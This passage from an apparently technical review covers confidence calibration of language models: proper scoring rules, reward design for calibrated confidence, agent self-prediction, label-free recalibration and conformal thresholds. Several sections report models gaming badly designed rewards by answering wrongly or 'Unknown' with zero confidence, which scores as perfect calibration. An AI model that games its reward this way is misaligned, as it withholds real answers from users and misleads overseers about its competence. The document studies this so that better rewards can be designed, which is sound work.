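p·[1 − (1 − S)²] − (1 − p)·S² = p² − (S − p)².

The second term is zero only if S = p, so the model's average score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. At p = 0.7, a stated confidence of 0.7 scores 0.49 on average, whereas 1.0 scores 0.40 and 0.5 scores 0.45. Setting S = p gives an average score of p², which rises with p, so the model also scores higher by answering more accurately.

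The reward needs a term for correctness. With the penalty −(S − Y)² alone, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 0.7 earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest possible reward.

A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it can cause the same problem even with a reward for correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards* compares the two penalties on a toy prediction task. With the Brier penalty, the model had an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, so its accuracy, ECE and Brier score were all 0.00.

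*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier penalty's upper limit of 1, since a logarithmic penalty has no limit. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that a limit is neither sufficient nor necessary. Let f(S) be the reward for a right answer and g(S) the reward for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p). For a proper rule, its slope is f(p) − g(p), because a small change in the stated confidence has no first-order effect at the optimum. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the slope can't be negative anywhere if

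f(0) ≥ g(0).

At zero confidence, a right answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one. RLCR just meets this condition, giving both a reward of 0. Doubling the Brier penalty keeps it bounded but gives a right answer at zero confidence a reward of −1. A model then gets more reward on average by answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right is below one half. With correctness plus an ordinary logarithmic penalty, that threshold is about 0.65.

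### What happened with different rewards

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with these and other rewards. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. BigMath and DeepMath contain mathematics problems. The modified HotpotQA set contains questions about a group of documents, from which the researchers removed two at random.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
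|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

With the double Brier penalty, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This matches the theory, since giving up improves the score only when the chance of success is low. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a test of calibration alone would have rated as perfect.

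The hybrid reward is S for a right answer and S + log(1 − S) for a wrong one. It has no lower limit but gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy with such rewards as largely similar to accuracy with a correctness-only reward, but on the easy DeepMath problems it was 20 points lower with the hybrid. Removing the incentive to answer wrongly therefore doesn't guarantee that training goes equally well. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, RLCR was also 9.9 points less accurate than GRPO. Part of the reason may be that a model with success rate p that reports its confidence honestly has an expected reward of p² instead of p. At a success rate of 10%, one more point of accuracy adds only about 0.2 points to the expected reward.

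Proper rewards can also differ in how they treat small errors. The hybrid reward penalizes slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, and other rewards do the opposite. All have the same optimum, but training never reaches it exactly. In most of Tan and colleagues' runs, rewards that punished overconfidence more strongly produced more cautious models, so a developer can choose the direction of the remaining error.

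The best training target also depends on when the model states its confidence. *CALIBER* has a model state its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. It trains the first confidence toward the success rate of all sampled responses to the question, and the second toward the outcome of the particular response. With a squared penalty, either target gives the first confidence the same optimum, but the success rate is less noisy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the method lowered ECE on mathematics problems by 52.5% compared with the best single-confidence method.

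### Recorded and live agents

A developer can train a multi-step agent's confidence on recorded episodes or on episodes the agent produces during training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried both with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence, S, that the episode would succeed. The reward included 1 − (S − Y)², where Y was the outcome of the episode.

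The recordings came from the untrained agent. During training, the model read the beginning of a recorded episode and wrote the next action and a confidence, but the environment never carried out that action. The label was always the outcome of the recording, even if the model chose a different action, so the confidence was trained to predict the untrained agent's success.

AUROC on new recordings rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 in three text-based environments. However, a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two variables, the trained confidence had AUROCs of 0.63–0.81, so it contained some information beyond step number and output length.

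In live training, the agent attempted household tasks in the ALFWorld environment, and the outcomes served as labels. Four versions of the reward lowered ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful episodes, and average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. Always reporting a confidence of 0.057 would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents had Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054.

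The agent learned something beyond the average. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, mostly because the agent recognized earlier which tasks were too hard. Hathidara had decided in advance to judge the method by its ability to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task, and no version met that criterion. In another environment, TextWorld, this ability improved in the first steps.

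The study doesn't show that live training is better than training on recordings, because Hathidara evaluated them using different episodes and measures. But only live training adjusts the target as the agent changes.

### Why training data needs wrong answers

Using only the current model's answers as training data can also worsen calibration. Ni and colleagues trained a second network on new responses from the finished GRPO model, using the same questions and the same number of responses as for CoCal. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.120, compared with 0.096 for CoCal, which had learned from responses collected throughout training. Ni and colleagues suggest that the many errors from early in training helped reduce overconfidence. Another possible reason is that the finished model had already trained on those questions, so its success on them could overstate its success on new ones. The test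 still has to use the finished model's responses to new questions.

In a preregistered experiment, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested a case where almost no failures remain. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The number of correct answers to each question set a target confidence between 5% and 95%, which the model was meant to learn to state after a single answer.

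The plan was to avoid training on false answers by keeping only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right. This removed nearly every example with a low confidence target, including all 729 questions the model never got right. The model could then do well in training by always stating 95% confidence. On new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the experiment failed by its own criteria.

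Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, including the failures, which was not part of the plan. This restored the confidence signal, with AUROC rising to 0.774, while a control with randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The new scores were still not calibrated. The model almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and these answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time. Mapping the two scores to those accuracies would remove the calibration error of about 0.18 without further training. Accuracy again fell to about 50%.

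### Recalibration without labels

A developer without labels can calibrate a model by using another model as a reference. One option is to match the model's entropy to that of a calibrated earlier version. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes another, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), which adjusts a post-trained model's confidence to match a pretrained model's, but only on questions where both give the same answer. On those questions the two models are right equally often, so confidence that is calibrated for one is also calibrated for the other. DACA excludes questions where they disagree because the pretrained model's confidence then refers to a different answer.

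With Gemma 3 as the pretrained model, DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.23% to 6.99%. The method depends on the pretrained model being calibrated on the task. It also fits the correction on questions where the two models agree, which may be easier than the rest. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested.

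In their own method, BASC, the developer samples two answers to each unlabeled question and records whether they agree. A single comparison gives little information about one question, but the average over many questions with similar confidence scores is informative. If second answers agree with 72% of the first answers that scored 0.9, the method replaces that score with 0.72. Isotonic regression fits this mapping across all scores, and after that the model needs only one answer per question.

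The table shows averages over 36 combinations of reasoning model and question set.

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token probability with BASC | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Learned score with BASC, five answers per training question | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Learned score with correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |

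BASC removed most of the calibration error in token probabilities but couldn't make them better at ranking answers. The correction also didn't always carry over to new questions. When Zollo and colleagues transferred corrections between two sets of mathematics problems, recalibrated token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.101 without correction. The learned score, which is computed from the model's internal activations, was more robust, with an ECE of 0.095.

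Zollo and colleagues prove that the recalibrated score approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of questions grows. The error bound shrinks roughly with the sixth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes at least 64 times as many questions. More importantly, the guarantee covers agreement, not correctness, so BASC can give high confidence to a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

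More samples from the same model can't reveal such errors. Even when measured over 100 samples, agreement had an ECE of 0.144 on factual and science questions, compared with 0.037 on mathematics. A pretrained model may not reveal them either, because a post-trained model can inherit its mistakes. A small number of labels is most useful for finding these errors. If people check 300 randomly chosen answers on which the samples agreed and find no errors, the error rate among such answers is below 1% with 95% confidence.

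### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction uses labeled data to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, even if the confidence score is badly calibrated. Suppose a developer has 99 calibration questions and records how many answers the model had to write to get one right for each question. If the 90th smallest count is six, then six answers to a new question will include a right one with a probability of at least 90%.

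This holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the others, its count is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with n calibration examples and a target of γ, the threshold is the value at rank (n + 1)γ, rounded up to a whole number.

This argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Harder questions, a new sampling temperature or a retrained model can violate this, because the new counts then tend to be higher or lower than the old ones. Calibrating on single answers and applying the threshold to the best of several answers also violates it.

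*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the conformal method to generative models. It can stop sampling answers to a question once an answer's confidence score passes a calibrated threshold, so easy questions get shorter lists of answers. The questions, each taken together with its sampled answers, have to be exchangeable, but tokens within an answer and answers to the same question don't. On trivia questions, the lists contained a right answer at about the target rate or above it, and for most targets they were shorter than those from an earlier conformal method.

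The guarantee is that the list contains at least one right answer, but it doesn't identify which one. It is also an average over questions, so a 90% guarantee could mean 99% on easy questions and 81% on equally common hard ones. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also applied the method to web agents, with a guarantee that at least one of several attempts succeeds. They used an automatic judge to score success, so the judge's errors carry over to the guarantee. If no list can reach the target, the system can abstain, which can count as meeting the target under the formal guarantee.

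Calibration requires more care when cases are selected in several stages. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, study systems in which each stage sets a threshold and only the cases that pass go on to the next stage. If a developer uses the surviving calibration cases to improve the next stage's score and then again to set that stage's threshold, the score has been fitted to those cases but not to the test case, so the calibration and test cases are no longer exchangeable.

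At worst, each reused case lowers the threshold's guaranteed rank among the new cases by one. Suppose a developer sets a 90% threshold with 99 cases, 50 of which helped fit the score. The threshold is at rank 90 among all 99 cases, but its guaranteed rank among the 49 new ones is only 40, so the guaranteed rate is (90 − 50)/(49 + 1), or 80%. If all 99 cases are reused, there is no guarantee.

Yang and colleagues restore the guarantee by using new calibration data at every stage. With two stages at 90% each, a case passes both with a probability of at least 81%. In a simulated inventory problem with three stages, the success rate was 81.98% for a target of 81.82%. Each added stage requires more calibration data. A stage with a 90% target needs at least nine surviving cases to set a finite threshold, and one with a 99% target needs at least 99.

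Their proof assumes that all cases come from one fixed distribution and that only the selection changes. In a self-training loop, the model that writes the answers also changes, so a large pool of answers labeled at the start would not be enough. To keep a conformal guarantee, the developer has to sample and label new answers from the current model in every round.
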